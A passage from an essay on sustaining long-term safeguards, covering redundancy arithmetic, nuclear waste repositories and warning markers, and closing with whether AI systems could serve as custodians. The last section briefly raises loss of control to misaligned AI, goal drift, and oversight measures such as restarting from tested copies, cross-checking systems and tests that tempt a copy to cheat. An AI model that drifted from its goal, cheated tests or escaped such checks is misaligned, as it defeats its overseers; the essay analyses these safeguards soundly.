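*Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System with Different Failure Rate* (Li, 2016) gives a longer derivation of the same formula for pairs of machines.

A single custodian with a 1 percent chance of lapsing each year lasts 100 years on average. Adding a second without any repair raises the average only to 150 years. But if repairing a lapsed custodian takes a year, the average rises to about 5,150 years, because the protection fails only if one custodian lapses while the other is being repaired. This pair has an 82 percent chance of lasting a millennium, compared with about 4 in 100,000 for a single custodian. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, each repair would have to take no more than about 19 days.

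The repair time has to include the time it takes to notice the lapse. A Superfund review every five years would find a lapse, on average, two and a half years after it began. If the repair then took another year, the pair would last about 1,600 years instead of 5,150. Some repairs take much longer, such as the one at Ise, which took more than a century.

The formula also assumes that a lapse is no harder to repair after ten years than after ten days. That is probably wrong, judging by how hard it was to remake Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads, years after production had stopped.

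### When one event stops both

A bigger problem is that the formula treats the two custodians as independent. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled the cooling of several fuel pools, and the act of 1547 abolished chantries all over England.

*Markov Methods*, a set of teaching slides on reliability by Lundteigen and Rausand, accounts for shared failures by splitting each component's failure rate into a part that affects that component alone and a part that affects all components together. If a tenth of a custodian's lapses are shared, each custodian lapses alone at a rate of 0.9 percent a year, and events that stop both occur at 0.1 percent a year. With one-year repairs, the average time before both are lapsed at once then drops from 5,150 years to about 860.

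| Average time to notice and repair a lapse | Average time to joint failure, all lapses independent | A tenth of lapses shared |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 150 years | 147 years |
| 10 years | 650 years | 441 years |
| 1 year | 5,150 years | 864 years |
| 1 month | 60,150 years | 987 years |

The shared events alone would end the protection after 1,000 years on average. Faster repair can't push the average above that, and neither can adding a third or a tenth custodian if the same event would stop them too. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years at these rates, at most about one lapse in a thousand could be shared, even if repairs were instant.

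Nobody knows this share for real custodians. A tenth may well be optimistic for two agencies in the same country, because they depend on the same government and economy. Custodians in different countries would be safer in this respect, though they might take longer to notice each other's lapses.

### Digital archives

People who preserve computer files have studied this problem in detail, and their results are unusually clear because faults in files are easy to define. A disk can fail visibly, or a file on it can become corrupted without anyone noticing.

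In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled the same data stored on two disks. On average, each disk had an obvious failure every 160 years and a hidden fault every 32 years. Restoring a failed disk from the other copy took 20 minutes, but nobody could repair a hidden fault until something read the damaged file and found it.

If nobody checked the copies, the data lasted 32 years on average, because a hidden fault in one copy would go unnoticed until the other failed too. If a program checked them three times a year, the average rose to about 6,100 years. (The formula for two custodians gives about half that for these disks, because it allows for either copy failing first, but the improvement is still large.) Baker and colleagues then assumed that a second fault would come ten times faster after the first, and the average fell to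 about 610 years.

Extra copies of data add much less protection when their failures are correlated. In one model, with independent, obvious failures and 20-minute repairs, each extra copy multiplies the expected life of the data by about 4 million. With the strongest correlation the researchers considered reasonable, it multiplies it by only ten.

A single event can disrupt many disks, or both a data centre and its backup. When a researcher at Berkeley logged every fault among 368 disks for six months, one power cut accounted for 22 percent of machine restarts. The attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, and a backup centre across the river took over as planned. But staff couldn't reach the backup centre through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it stopped too.

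Baker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping copies in different places, under different managers and on different hardware and software. One of them, David Rosenthal, worked at Stanford's libraries on LOCKSS, a system that regularly audits libraries' copies and repairs damaged ones. Such a system can compare two copies of a file exactly and with little effort. It could do the same with an AI system's stored goals, but institutions such as water boards can't be compared this way.

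Baker and colleagues consider economic faults the biggest threat to digital preservation, because power, repairs and new equipment cost money every year. A digital archive might not survive a few years without a budget, as a box of paper often can.

It is also very hard to check that an archive is good enough. In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2008) proposed measuring storage by its bit half-life, the time after which a bit (a one or a zero) has a 50 percent chance of having flipped. For a petabyte, which is 8 million billion bits, to have an even chance of lasting a century unchanged, the bit half-life has to be 8 × 10^17 years, about 58 million times the age of the universe. An experiment to confirm such a figure would cost too much and finish too late to be useful, so Rosenthal called bit preservation "in a very specific sense an unsolvable problem".

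Claims that a custodian is very reliable are also hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that custodians lapse less than once every 95,000 years, someone would have to observe them for a combined 285,000 years or so without seeing a lapse. Observing all of the roughly 100 sites in the Energy Department's Office of Legacy Management at once, that would take about 2,850 years.

### Lasting forever

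Some hazards, such as the arsenic at Giant Mine, never fade, so it matters whether a protection could last indefinitely. Let *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on be the lapse rates in successive years. The chance of never lapsing is

(1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × (1 − *a*₃) × …

If no single year makes a lapse certain, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … is finite. When the yearly rates are small, the chance of lasting forever is close to e^(−sum). Daepp and colleagues use the equivalent rule for companies, which is that all of them eventually disappear only if the accumulated risk becomes infinite.

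A constant lapse rate, however small, adds up to infinity over time, so a protection has a chance of lasting forever only if the rate keeps falling fast enough. If a custodian's lapse rate starts at 1 percent a year and is 1/(100 + *t*) after *t* years, its chance of lasting *t* years is 100/(100 + *t*). That chance is 10 percent after 900 years and 1 percent after 9,900, and it approaches zero. If the rate falls faster, as 100/(100 + *t*)², it adds up to 1 over all future time. The chance of lasting forever is then about 37 percent, the same as the chance of lasting one century at a constant 1 percent.

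None of the measured lifetimes comes close to meeting this condition. The risk of ending stays about level as companies age, while for premodern states it rises and then levels off. For constitutions it falls by only about a quarter between the ages of 15 and 50, and some of that fall may be because the weaker ones have already failed.

### Ord and Thorstad

The philosophers Toby Ord and David Thorstad have applied this kind of arithmetic to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. They have drawn very different lessons from it.

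In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity should aim for existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Holding the risk at 1 percent a century would not be enough, because humanity would then last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent to 0.81 percent and so on, the risks would add up to only 10 percent over all future time. Humanity would then have a 90.46 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to living within a strict risk budget.

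The condition is a little looser if the future is finite. In *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's argument, Aird imagines a limit of a trillion years, perhaps set by the death of the last stars. Over that period, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 percent.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that people can believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20 percent this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He begins with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 percent, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century.

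In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and all that might follow. The cut raises the chance of surviving by *fr*, and multiplying the two cancels the *r*. Halving this century's risk would be worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. Even cutting the risk by 90 percent in every century, starting from 20 percent, would be worth only 45 centuries.

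Thorstad thinks the best escape from this result is the idea that humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which the risk will drop to a very low level. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends.

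A risk of 0.01 percent a century means one catastrophe per million years on average. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, could still be fighting risks millions of years from now. He also thinks Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. More unity between nations would help, for example, but the largest countries already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. He estimates that uniting the world could make a large country's government care at most twenty times more about existential risk, which is much too small an increase for the argument to work.

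Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer, and so push the risk towards zero. But the model blames the risk on consumption, while people who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous in its own right, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it. And the result depends on societies dividing their resources in the best possible way, which they rarely do. (Thorstad sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils, because it raises too many other questions.)

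Ord gives reasons to think that humanity could make the risk fall over time. Better institutions or a better understanding of the dangers would lower the risk for many centuries, so each generation would not have to start again. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

Ord and Thorstad agree about the mathematics. Ord's series shows that a steadily falling risk would be enough, but Thorstad questions whether we should expect risk to fall that way. His scepticism is reasonable given the record of human institutions.

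However, each of Thorstad's results assumes a particular level of future risk, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk will be 20 percent a century for two centuries and then fall to 0.01 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the case in which the risk falls.

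Uncertainty about the lapse rate has a similar effect on estimates for a single custodian. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.001 percent a year, the custodian has a 45 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would give a chance of practically zero. A protection's chance of lasting a very long time therefore comes mostly from the possibility that its lapse rate is far lower than any that researchers have measured for human institutions.

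## Which safeguards work without a custodian, and how do they fail?

Because custodians can be unreliable, American regulators limit how much a repository's designers may count on them. EPA's *Assurance requirements* (2006), which covers spent fuel and other long-lived waste, calls for guarding a disposal site for as long as is practicable. But it allows the safety assessment, which calculates how much radioactivity might escape, to assume guards for only the first 100 years after disposal. EPA's *Active institutional controls* (2006) sets the same limit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a deep repository in New Mexico.

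### The 100-year limit

Low-level radioactive waste has a similar limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Institutional requirements* require the federal or state government that owns the land to control access, monitor the site and make minor repairs. Planners may rely on this work for no more than 100 years after the owner takes over. The commission's *Protection of individuals from inadvertent intrusion* requires the design to protect anyone who accidentally comes across the waste at any time after the controls end.

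Much of this waste will be fairly harmless after a century, when about a tenth of the caesium-137 remains, and the commission allows shallow burial of that waste without special barriers. More dangerous waste has to go deeper or under a barrier designed to last 500 years, after which only about a hundred-thousandth of the caesium will be left.

The 100-year limit stops planners from making up for a bad site by assuming it will always be guarded. It is not a prediction that the guards will leave in year 101. If planners could assume that guards would keep everyone away for 10,000 years, almost any site would pass the assessment. Guards also look cheap at the planning stage, because most of their wages fall due long after the planners have retired.

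For a very long-lived hazard, the limit excludes little real protection. Suppose a custodian has a lapse rate of 0.1 percent a year, a twentieth of the rate for a 50-year-old constitution. On average, it would provide about 900 years of care after the first century, none of which the assessment could count. But those years are only 9 percent of the 10,000 that WIPP has to cover. The limit matters more for a hazard that lasts 300 years, since the same custodian would have a 74 percent chance of still being in place at the end.

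Regulators trust markers and records a little more. Under a rule in FindLaw's *Passive institutional controls*, WIPP's planners may treat accidental drilling as less likely if the EPA accepts that future drillers will find and understand the warnings. The lower estimate can apply for several hundred years at most, and planners may never assume that warnings rule out drilling entirely.

As at Spring Valley, though, a warning protects nobody if no one reads it.

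Most of the protection therefore has to come from the site. The EPA requires several types of barrier, both engineered and natural. It also tells planners to avoid places where people might later look for minerals, oil or scarce water, unless the site's other advantages make up for the risk. WIPP depends on that exception, because its salt beds are in a region full of oil and gas wells and potash mines.

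### Onkalo's five barriers

Finland is the country closest to leaving its spent fuel without a custodian. On October 22, 2026, the government granted an operating licence to Onkalo, a repository on the island of Olkiluoto. The licence is the world's first for a spent fuel repository and came 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

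Posiva, the company that built Onkalo, has not started burying fuel there. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the Finnish regulator, STUK, must inspect the plant first, and that Posiva has given no starting date. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which will fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 a year until the 2120s. Workers will then fill and close the tunnels, and the Finnish state will become responsible for the fuel. Onkalo will therefore need competent operators for about a century before it can work without them.

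After that, the repository has to protect people for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million (World Nuclear News, *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, 2026). STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years since 2000 supervising the project and checking whether the repository can do this (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026).

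The fuel is the innermost barrier. It consists mostly of uranium dioxide, a ceramic that hardly dissolves in oxygen-free water. In *Final thoughts*, nuclear waste specialists Ewing and Grambow (2025) explain that hydrogen slows the dissolving further. They also point to Oklo in Gabon, where natural uranium deposits sustained nuclear reactions about two billion years ago and geologists can still study how far the products have moved. However, some of the radioactive material in spent fuel would escape almost as soon as water reached it.

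A canister keeps the water out. Its cast-iron insert withstands the pressure of the groundwater and the surrounding clay, and its copper shell, about 5 centimetres thick, resists corrosion. Sweden plans to use the same design in its own repository at Forsmark, and most of the published argument about the design comes from Sweden.

Workers pack bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, around each canister. Wet bentonite is so tight that water can't flow through it, so dissolved substances can move through only by diffusion, which is very slow. The clay also cushions the canister against small movements of the rock. Some of the best evidence for slow diffusion comes from natural clay formations. Ewing and Grambow cite formations in which scientists have traced the movement of dissolved chlorine over millions of years, much longer than any experiment. However, an undisturbed formation differs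 from a ring of clay that a machine has placed in a hole.

The bedrock, about 430 metres of it at Onkalo, separates the fuel from people and weather. It also slows the groundwater, and its minerals use up oxygen that would otherwise attack the copper. This protection depends heavily on where the cracks are. At Forsmark, the Swedish regulator expects 60 percent of the canister holes to have no connection to a water-bearing fracture.

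The last barrier is more swelling clay, which workers will pack into the tunnels used to bring in the waste. The clay is meant to stop water from flowing along the tunnels, and Nuclear Engineering International describes end plugs that hold it in place.

### The argument about copper

The canister is the most disputed barrier. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court asked for more evidence on five questions about how its copper would behave. SKB, the company planning the Forsmark repository, then tried to answer them. The Swedish government approved the repository in January 2022.

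One question was how far plain water can corrode copper. Copper can react with water to form an oxide and hydrogen, but the reaction stops once the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about a billionth of a bar. In 2007 Peter Szakálos and colleagues at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, reported experiments suggesting that a different copper compound forms and that the reaction stops only at about a thousandth of a bar. That pressure is a million times higher, so corrosion could go much further.

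The Swedish regulator concluded that this reaction would not matter. *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023) gives the regulator's reasons. Other researchers had tried several times to isolate the proposed compound and failed. Even if the compound exists, the reaction would be negligible because substances move so slowly through the clay and rock.

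Sulphide is a more serious threat. Microbes underground produce it, and it turns copper into copper sulphide. How fast this happens depends mainly on how much sulphide gets through the clay to the metal, so the regulator tested a case in which most of the clay had eroded around all 6,000 Swedish canisters and the groundwater contained a lot of sulphide. It found that only a handful of canisters would fail within a million years.

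In an even more pessimistic calculation, every canister has failed by the day the repository closes. The people most exposed would then receive a peak dose of about 1 millisievert a year, which is close to natural background radiation. But Sweden's limit is a one-in-a-million yearly risk of harm, which corresponds to roughly 0.014 millisieverts a year. The peak dose would be about 70 times that, so the clay and rock probably couldn't meet the Swedish standard without the canisters.

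The copper has corroded very little in experiments so far. In 2001, SKB buried full-size canisters containing heaters in an underground laboratory, and it recovered the last ones in 2024 and 2025. *Analysis of copper samples from the canister in deposition hole 4* (Meroufel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a layer of corrosion about 3 micrometres thick on a canister buried for 23 years. The canister's copper shell is more than 10,000 times thicker.

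One can't simply extend that rate into the future. Meroufel and colleagues think the corrosion came from oxygen left in the hole at the start, so it should have slowed. But they found no sulphide corrosion, so we can learn little from the test about the threat that matters most later. The test also involved no radiation, and one sample contained more hydrogen than they could explain. The 23 years are about 0.02 percent of 100,000 years.

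Some researchers also think sulphide could make stressed copper crack, which would be worse than slow, even corrosion. Strömberg and colleagues reported that no experiment had produced such cracks at sulphide levels below about 100 times the highest they expect in the groundwater. *KTH-forskare avvisar SKB-kritik av viktig kopparstudie*, from the Swedish environmental group MKG, describes how KTH researchers have defended their study of this cracking against SKB's criticism. The regulator is still funding research on how corrosive substances get into copper. Chalmers' *Revealing the penetration and distribution of corrosive species* lists the project as running from 2026 to 2028.

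The critics have raised real questions about the chemistry, but they haven't shown that enough canisters would fail early to make the repository dangerous. The regulator's case is stronger because it doesn't require the regulator to be right on every disputed point about copper, though it does depend heavily on the clay.

### Barriers that fail together

Onkalo's five barriers can't back each other up as well as independent ones could. Ewing and Grambow point out that redundant barriers often depend on each other. For example, waste dissolves slowly partly because the clay or rock around it lets in little water.

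An ice age could strain several of these barriers at once. A thick ice sheet would raise the pressure on the canisters, and fresh meltwater could wash away clay that salty groundwater does not. Large earthquakes might follow when the ice melted. Engineers have allowed for some of this by designing the Swedish canister for a pressure of about 50 megapascals, when it would normally face about 14. Two custodians in one country could also fail from a common cause, but geologists can study earlier ice ages to estimate how bad the damage to a repository might be.

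Ewing and Grambow also criticise people who, when a study casts doubt on one barrier, reply that it doesn't matter because the others will hold. Anyone who says this about each barrier in turn has given up the redundancy that was supposed to make the repository safe.

Nobody has yet observed how a sealed repository for spent fuel performs, even for a year. We have more experience with other structures that were expected to protect something with little attention, and three of them have needed rescuing.

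### The Asse II mine

Asse II is an old salt mine in northern Germany. Salt seemed a good place for radioactive waste because a salt bed that has lasted millions of years can't have had much water flowing through it. Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level waste in the mine. It was officially a research site, but West Germany used it to dispose of most of its waste of this kind.

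The salt had stayed dry for millions of years before anyone mined it. By the 1960s, miners had cut more than 100 large chambers into it, some within metres of the surrounding rock. The mine slowly deformed under the pressure, and since 1988 about 12 cubic metres of salty water have flowed in each day. The flooding of the neighbouring Asse I mine in 1906 had been a warning.

The disposal site was supposed to work without people, but workers now have to go underground every day to collect the water and take it to the surface before it can reach the waste. In 2024 less water began to arrive at the main collection point, and the operator had to find out where the rest was going.

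In 2010 the German radiation protection office compared filling the mine, moving the waste deeper and taking it all out. The office chose to take the waste out because it couldn't show that the waste would be safe if it stayed. A 2013 law made this the official plan. The operator then aimed to start in 2033, after digging a new shaft and building a place to put the waste. Some of the containers have probably corroded or broken, and nobody knows exactly what is in all of them.

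Asse is weak evidence against Onkalo, whose builders chose undisturbed rock and dug only the tunnels they needed. But Asse does show that evidence about a natural barrier may not apply after people have dug into it.

### The Svalbard seed vault

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores spare copies of the world's crop seeds inside a mountain on a Norwegian island in the Arctic. Since it opened in 2008, machines have kept the seeds at −18°C. If the power fails, the frozen ground around them, at about −3 or −4°C, should keep them from thawing for a long time.

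In October 2016, after unusually warm weather and heavy rain, water ran about 15 metres into the entrance tunnel of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault and froze. It didn't reach the seeds, which are more than 100 metres inside the mountain. When newspapers reported the leak in May 2017, a spokeswoman for the Norwegian government said the vault was supposed to manage without people, but that staff were now watching it around the clock.

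The builders had disturbed the frozen ground when they dug the tunnel, and had expected it to freeze again. It didn't, partly because the local climate was warming quickly. Norway replaced the entrance with a waterproof concrete tunnel, dug ditches to carry water away and moved equipment that gave off heat to a separate building. It set aside 100 million kroner for this in 2018, about twice what the whole vault had cost to build. (Giant Mine's frozen arsenic depends on cold air in a similar way.)

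The vault lost no seeds, but its designers had treated the cold as permanent, and it turned out to need maintenance. The seeds need custodians too, because they slowly die even when frozen, and the seed banks that sent them have to grow fresh ones.

### The arch over Chernobyl

The New Safe Confinement, a steel arch 257 metres wide, covers Chernobyl's destroyed reactor and the concrete shelter that workers built over it in a few months after the 1986 accident. Besides keeping radioactive dust in, the arch is supposed to let people dismantle the old shelter, using cranes that hang from the arch's roof.

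The arch over Chernobyl's ruined reactor was never an entirely passive safeguard. Nobody can safely repaint its steel, so machines blow dry air between its inner and outer skins to stop the steel from rusting. According to World Nuclear News' *Chernobyl shelter repairs*, the arch can withstand a severe tornado and a magnitude 6 earthquake, but its designers had not planned for missiles or drones.

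A drone hit the arch on February 14, 2025 and made a hole of about 15 square metres through both skins. A fire then smouldered in the membrane that makes the arch airtight, and firefighters had to cut over 340 more holes to put it out. The strike also damaged the cranes and the ventilation.

Radiation levels outside didn't rise. An International Atomic Energy Agency team later found that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to seal off the reactor, but that its load-bearing structure had no irreversible damage, as Reform.news' *IAEA Says Chernobyl Sarcophagus Has Lost Its Key Functions After February Attack* reports. The immediate danger is therefore small, but the steel is now exposed to damp air and can rust.

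The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which manages the site's international funding, wants full repairs by 2030. Its *Making Chornobyl safe* warns that if repairs take longer, corrosion would seriously threaten the arch's 100-year life. In 2025 the bank estimated that repairs would cost more than €100 million, but it now expects at least €500 million. The program that built the arch and stabilised the old shelter cost €2.1 billion.

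Other governments made a pledge in October that covers about half the repair bill, according to Mukhina (2026), *G7 pledges 260 million euros to repair Chornobyl's shield*. Pledges have since passed €300 million, according to Шульга, *Донори пообіцяли понад 300 млн євро на ремонт укриття ЧАЕС*. Chornobyl NPP announced that it has a €30 million grant for early engineering and purchases. Ракурс's *ЧАЭС начинает ремонтировать арку над четвертым энергоблоком, поврежденную «Шахедом» в 2025 году* reports a contract for temporary repairs, but the full repair is still to come, and the country is at war.

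Between 2005 and 2008, workers strengthened the old shelter to last up to 15 more years, and the plan was to take down its unstable parts by 2023. That work had not been done when the drone struck, and Ukraine's nuclear regulator says it can't be done with the arch in its present state. If part of the old shelter collapses, it could throw up a large cloud of radioactive dust under an arch that is no longer sealed.

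### Messages to people in 10,000 years

Copper and clay offer little protection against someone drilling through them. The main defence is to choose a deep site with nothing worth drilling for, and the second is to warn people. In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories asked 13 experts, including linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and an artist, how to mark WIPP for the next 10,000 years.

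The experts worked in two teams, and Sandia published their advice in 1993. They assumed that no present language would survive in a form most people could read, so they wanted a message in several layers, in the hope that if one stopped making sense, another might still work. The simplest layer would show only that people had made the place. Further layers would warn that it was dangerous, then explain why, and finally give technical details for anyone able to read them.

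One team wanted the landscape itself to frighten people and sketched fields of giant stone thorns and black blocks too hot to live among. The best-known line in the report, "This place is not a place of honor", describes the feeling such a landscape should convey.

A frightening monument might also attract people. Large, strange, ancient structures draw tourists and archaeologists, and grave robbers took Egyptian tombs as a sign of treasure. The experts knew this, and some thought that any marker had to explain clearly that nothing valuable lay below.

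Villagers along Japan's northeastern coast put up hundreds of stones after past tsunamis, some inscribed with warnings not to build any lower. In the hamlet of Aneyoshi people obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped below their houses. In many other places people built below the stones, even though most of the stones were about a century old or less, were written in a language everyone could read, and warned of a danger everyone had heard of.

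The Energy Department's later, less theatrical plan for WIPP includes a bank of earth about 10 metres high around the site, granite pillars with warnings in seven languages, and buried magnets that surveyors' instruments should detect. Copies of the records would go to archives around the world. The department asked the EPA to assume that these measures would prevent nearly all accidental drilling for about 700 years. The EPA refused in 1998 because it didn't think the department had justified the figure, and certified WIPP without that assumption.

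### The atomic priesthood

In a 1984 report for the Energy Department's waste program, the linguist Thomas Sebeok proposed a different approach, a relay of messages. He doubted that any single message could last 10,000 years, so each one would include a request that its readers rewrite it, every few generations, for the people who came after them.

He also proposed an "atomic priesthood" to make sure they did. This would be a group of scientists and other scholars who chose their own successors and knew the truth about the site. For everyone else, they would keep up legends and yearly rituals that made the place seem cursed. (Weinberg had already used a similar phrase in 1972, when he wrote of a "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons.)

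The relay makes sense because translating a text after 100 years is much easier than deciphering it after 10,000. But a priesthood is itself a custodian that can lapse, so it can't replace one. The legends would be even weaker. A false story teaches people to avoid a place without telling them the real reason, so they can't judge a new situation, just as the packers at Los Alamos couldn't when their instructions called for the wrong cat litter. People who stopped believing in the curse would have no other reason to stay away. A secret group that deceives people for their own good also fits poorly with the outside critics whom La Porte and Keller thought a custodian needed.

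The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, returned to the problem in 2011 with a project on preserving records, knowledge and memory. By its final report in 2019, the project had collected 35 methods, from archives and land registers to monuments, museums, art and local festivals. It recommended using many at once, so that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

One of its most practical proposals is a Key Information File, a document of about 40 pages that explains a repository to a general reader, with copies kept in many places. A larger set of essential records would give specialists what they need to understand the site or change it. Finland has started on something similar, as Posiva's licence requires the company to preserve the important data for the state to use after closure.

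The agency's project also aimed to keep people involved with a site for as long as possible, instead of relying on a monument that nobody visits. That makes the memory more likely to last, for the same reason that frequent practice helps other custodians, but somebody has to keep translating and copying files and organising the festival. Markers and records can delay forgetting, but the methods that seem most likely to work need the most upkeep.

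### The price of doing without a custodian

A passive safeguard costs a lot at the start. Onkalo has cost around €1 billion to build. The same money in a perpetual-care fund earning a 3 percent real return would pay for €30 million of guarding and repairs a year for as long as the fund survived. Onkalo is the better choice for fuel that stays dangerous for 100,000 years, because no fund has come close to lasting that long. For a hazard that fades in a century or two, the fund might be enough.

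The waste also becomes harder to get back. The EPA requires planners to choose a system that lets people remove most of the waste for a reasonable time after disposal, but the clay and rock that keep water out will also slow down anyone trying to repair a canister. Leaving the tunnels open would make repairs easier, but it would also let in water, air and possibly thieves. At Asse, workers put waste in over 11 years with no plan for retrieving it, and Germany has spent more than a decade preparing to remove it.

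The most serious drawback of a sealed site is that it can't adapt to a surprise. Posiva must send STUK a new safety assessment within ten years of receiving its licence, and further ones while the repository operates. If scientists studying copper find a problem in 2040, Posiva can change the canisters it hasn't yet buried and perhaps recover some of the others. After the 2120s, the same discovery would be much more expensive to act on, and perhaps no one would make it.

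Instruments could help detect trouble, but they have to send data to the surface, and a cable through a clay plug could also let water through. The EPA requires monitoring after disposal, but it therefore allows only methods that don't endanger the waste's isolation.

Asse, Svalbard and Chernobyl all had people nearby who noticed the damage and could respond. If Germany had filled Asse with loose salt and closed the shafts in 1978, water would probably still have come in ten years later, and nobody would have been underground to collect it.

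## Could AI systems keep a commitment for thousands of years?

It's hard to keep people on watch for thousands of years, and an AI custodian might last longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) present the fullest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in*, where they argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that competently pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

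Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. One example is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is a protective commitment that needs endless enforcement. Another is ensuring that people always revere a particular religion, which is roughly what the founder of a chantry was paying for.

### What the argument assumes

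AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Here it means AI good enough that someone could build a system to do every task at least as well, and as cheaply, as any particular human. Taken literally, that includes replacing a pump as well as reading its gauge. The argument doesn't need AI that is cleverer than people. It does need rich and determined backers, who are willing to spend heavily on stability. It has four steps:

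1. People can store a detailed goal for as long as they like without losing any of it.
2. They can build AI systems that pursue that goal.
3. They can stop those systems from drifting away from it.
4. If the institution starts out dominant, it can survive disasters and defeat anyone who tries to stop it.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, but they mostly do not address whether it is likely. A reader could accept every step of their argument and still expect that nobody will ever build such an institution.

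They are confident about storage and defence, but less sure about building the systems and preventing drift, because they can't identify and rule out every way a goal might change. They are especially confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stop changing. Ten thousand years at a waste site is much shorter, but the custodian there would probably have much less power behind it.

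### Storing the goal

Wear or a cosmic ray occasionally corrupts a bit in computer memory. Error correction can fix this by storing several copies of each bit and using the value that most of them share. In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a commenter named Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years.

Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary memory of about one flip per bit every 180 million years. At that rate, a single copy of a bit would have a 0.4 percent chance of surviving a billion years. If a computer kept five copies of every bit and reset them to the majority value once a day, an entire petabyte of data would have a 99.99 percent chance of surviving that long.

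Fires and earthquakes destroy whole buildings, so he put the data at five sites. If someone always replaced a lost site within a day, there would be a 99.96 percent chance of at least one site surviving throughout, even if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction every day. The 25 copies this requires in all would cost little if only a few crucial files needed them.

These figures assume that the sites fail independently. If an event that destroyed all five happened once every million years on average, the data would have almost no chance of lasting a billion years. It would still have a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, so storing the data is probably the easy part of keeping most protective commitments.

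The goal could be stored as a whole AI system instead of a text. The system would have spent a long time learning what its makers meant, including how they would handle awkward cases. Later custodians could start it up and ask it, whereas by the time of the Love Canal trial there was nobody left to ask.

A stored AI system, though, can only supply information it had when it was stored. It would not have helped anyone remake Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, because the original makers never knew a crucial detail of how it was made.

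### Building systems that pursue it

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the goal its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. But they think a custodian requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. The systems could be about as capable as humans, which makes them easier to check. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could keep faster, less trustworthy rivals out of use. And a system that enforced a weapons ban could misjudge some borderline cases, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

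They don't require the systems to be infallible either. An aligned system can make mistakes, but it never deliberately works against its institution.

Human custodians often let commitments lapse because they want other things. If an AI system could be built without such competing wants, it would avoid this problem. A system with no use for money would not empty a cemetery's care fund, and one without a career would not skip inspections to please a minister. But the cemetery's owner could still order the system to transfer the money, and whoever decides whose orders it obeys may also be motivated by money or career.

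Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves alignment, people would probably lose control to misaligned AI rather than carry on with human custodians as before. The arsenic would be a fairly minor worry compared with that loss of control.

### Keeping the goal from drifting

A custodian has to keep learning because groundwater moves, pumps change and the neighbours build houses. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, and new experiences can change them. If AI systems are similar, learning could cause goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal or rule the system was given. If an AI system instead kept its goal in a separate part that learning never changed, people could protect the goal just by protecting that part.

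The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that AI systems will have such a separate part. He also points out that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values often change a great deal.

Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume that the goal is not separate, and propose ways for an institution to cope. Suppose an AI system runs the water treatment plant at Giant Mine. Every month, the institution could restart the system from a thoroughly tested copy and give that copy only the records it needs. A second system could check the first one's decisions without reading everything that led to them. Testers could put copies through simulated emergencies, including some in which a copy could gain by cheating. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system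 and give each the evidence in a different order, since answers that depended on the order would indicate a fault.

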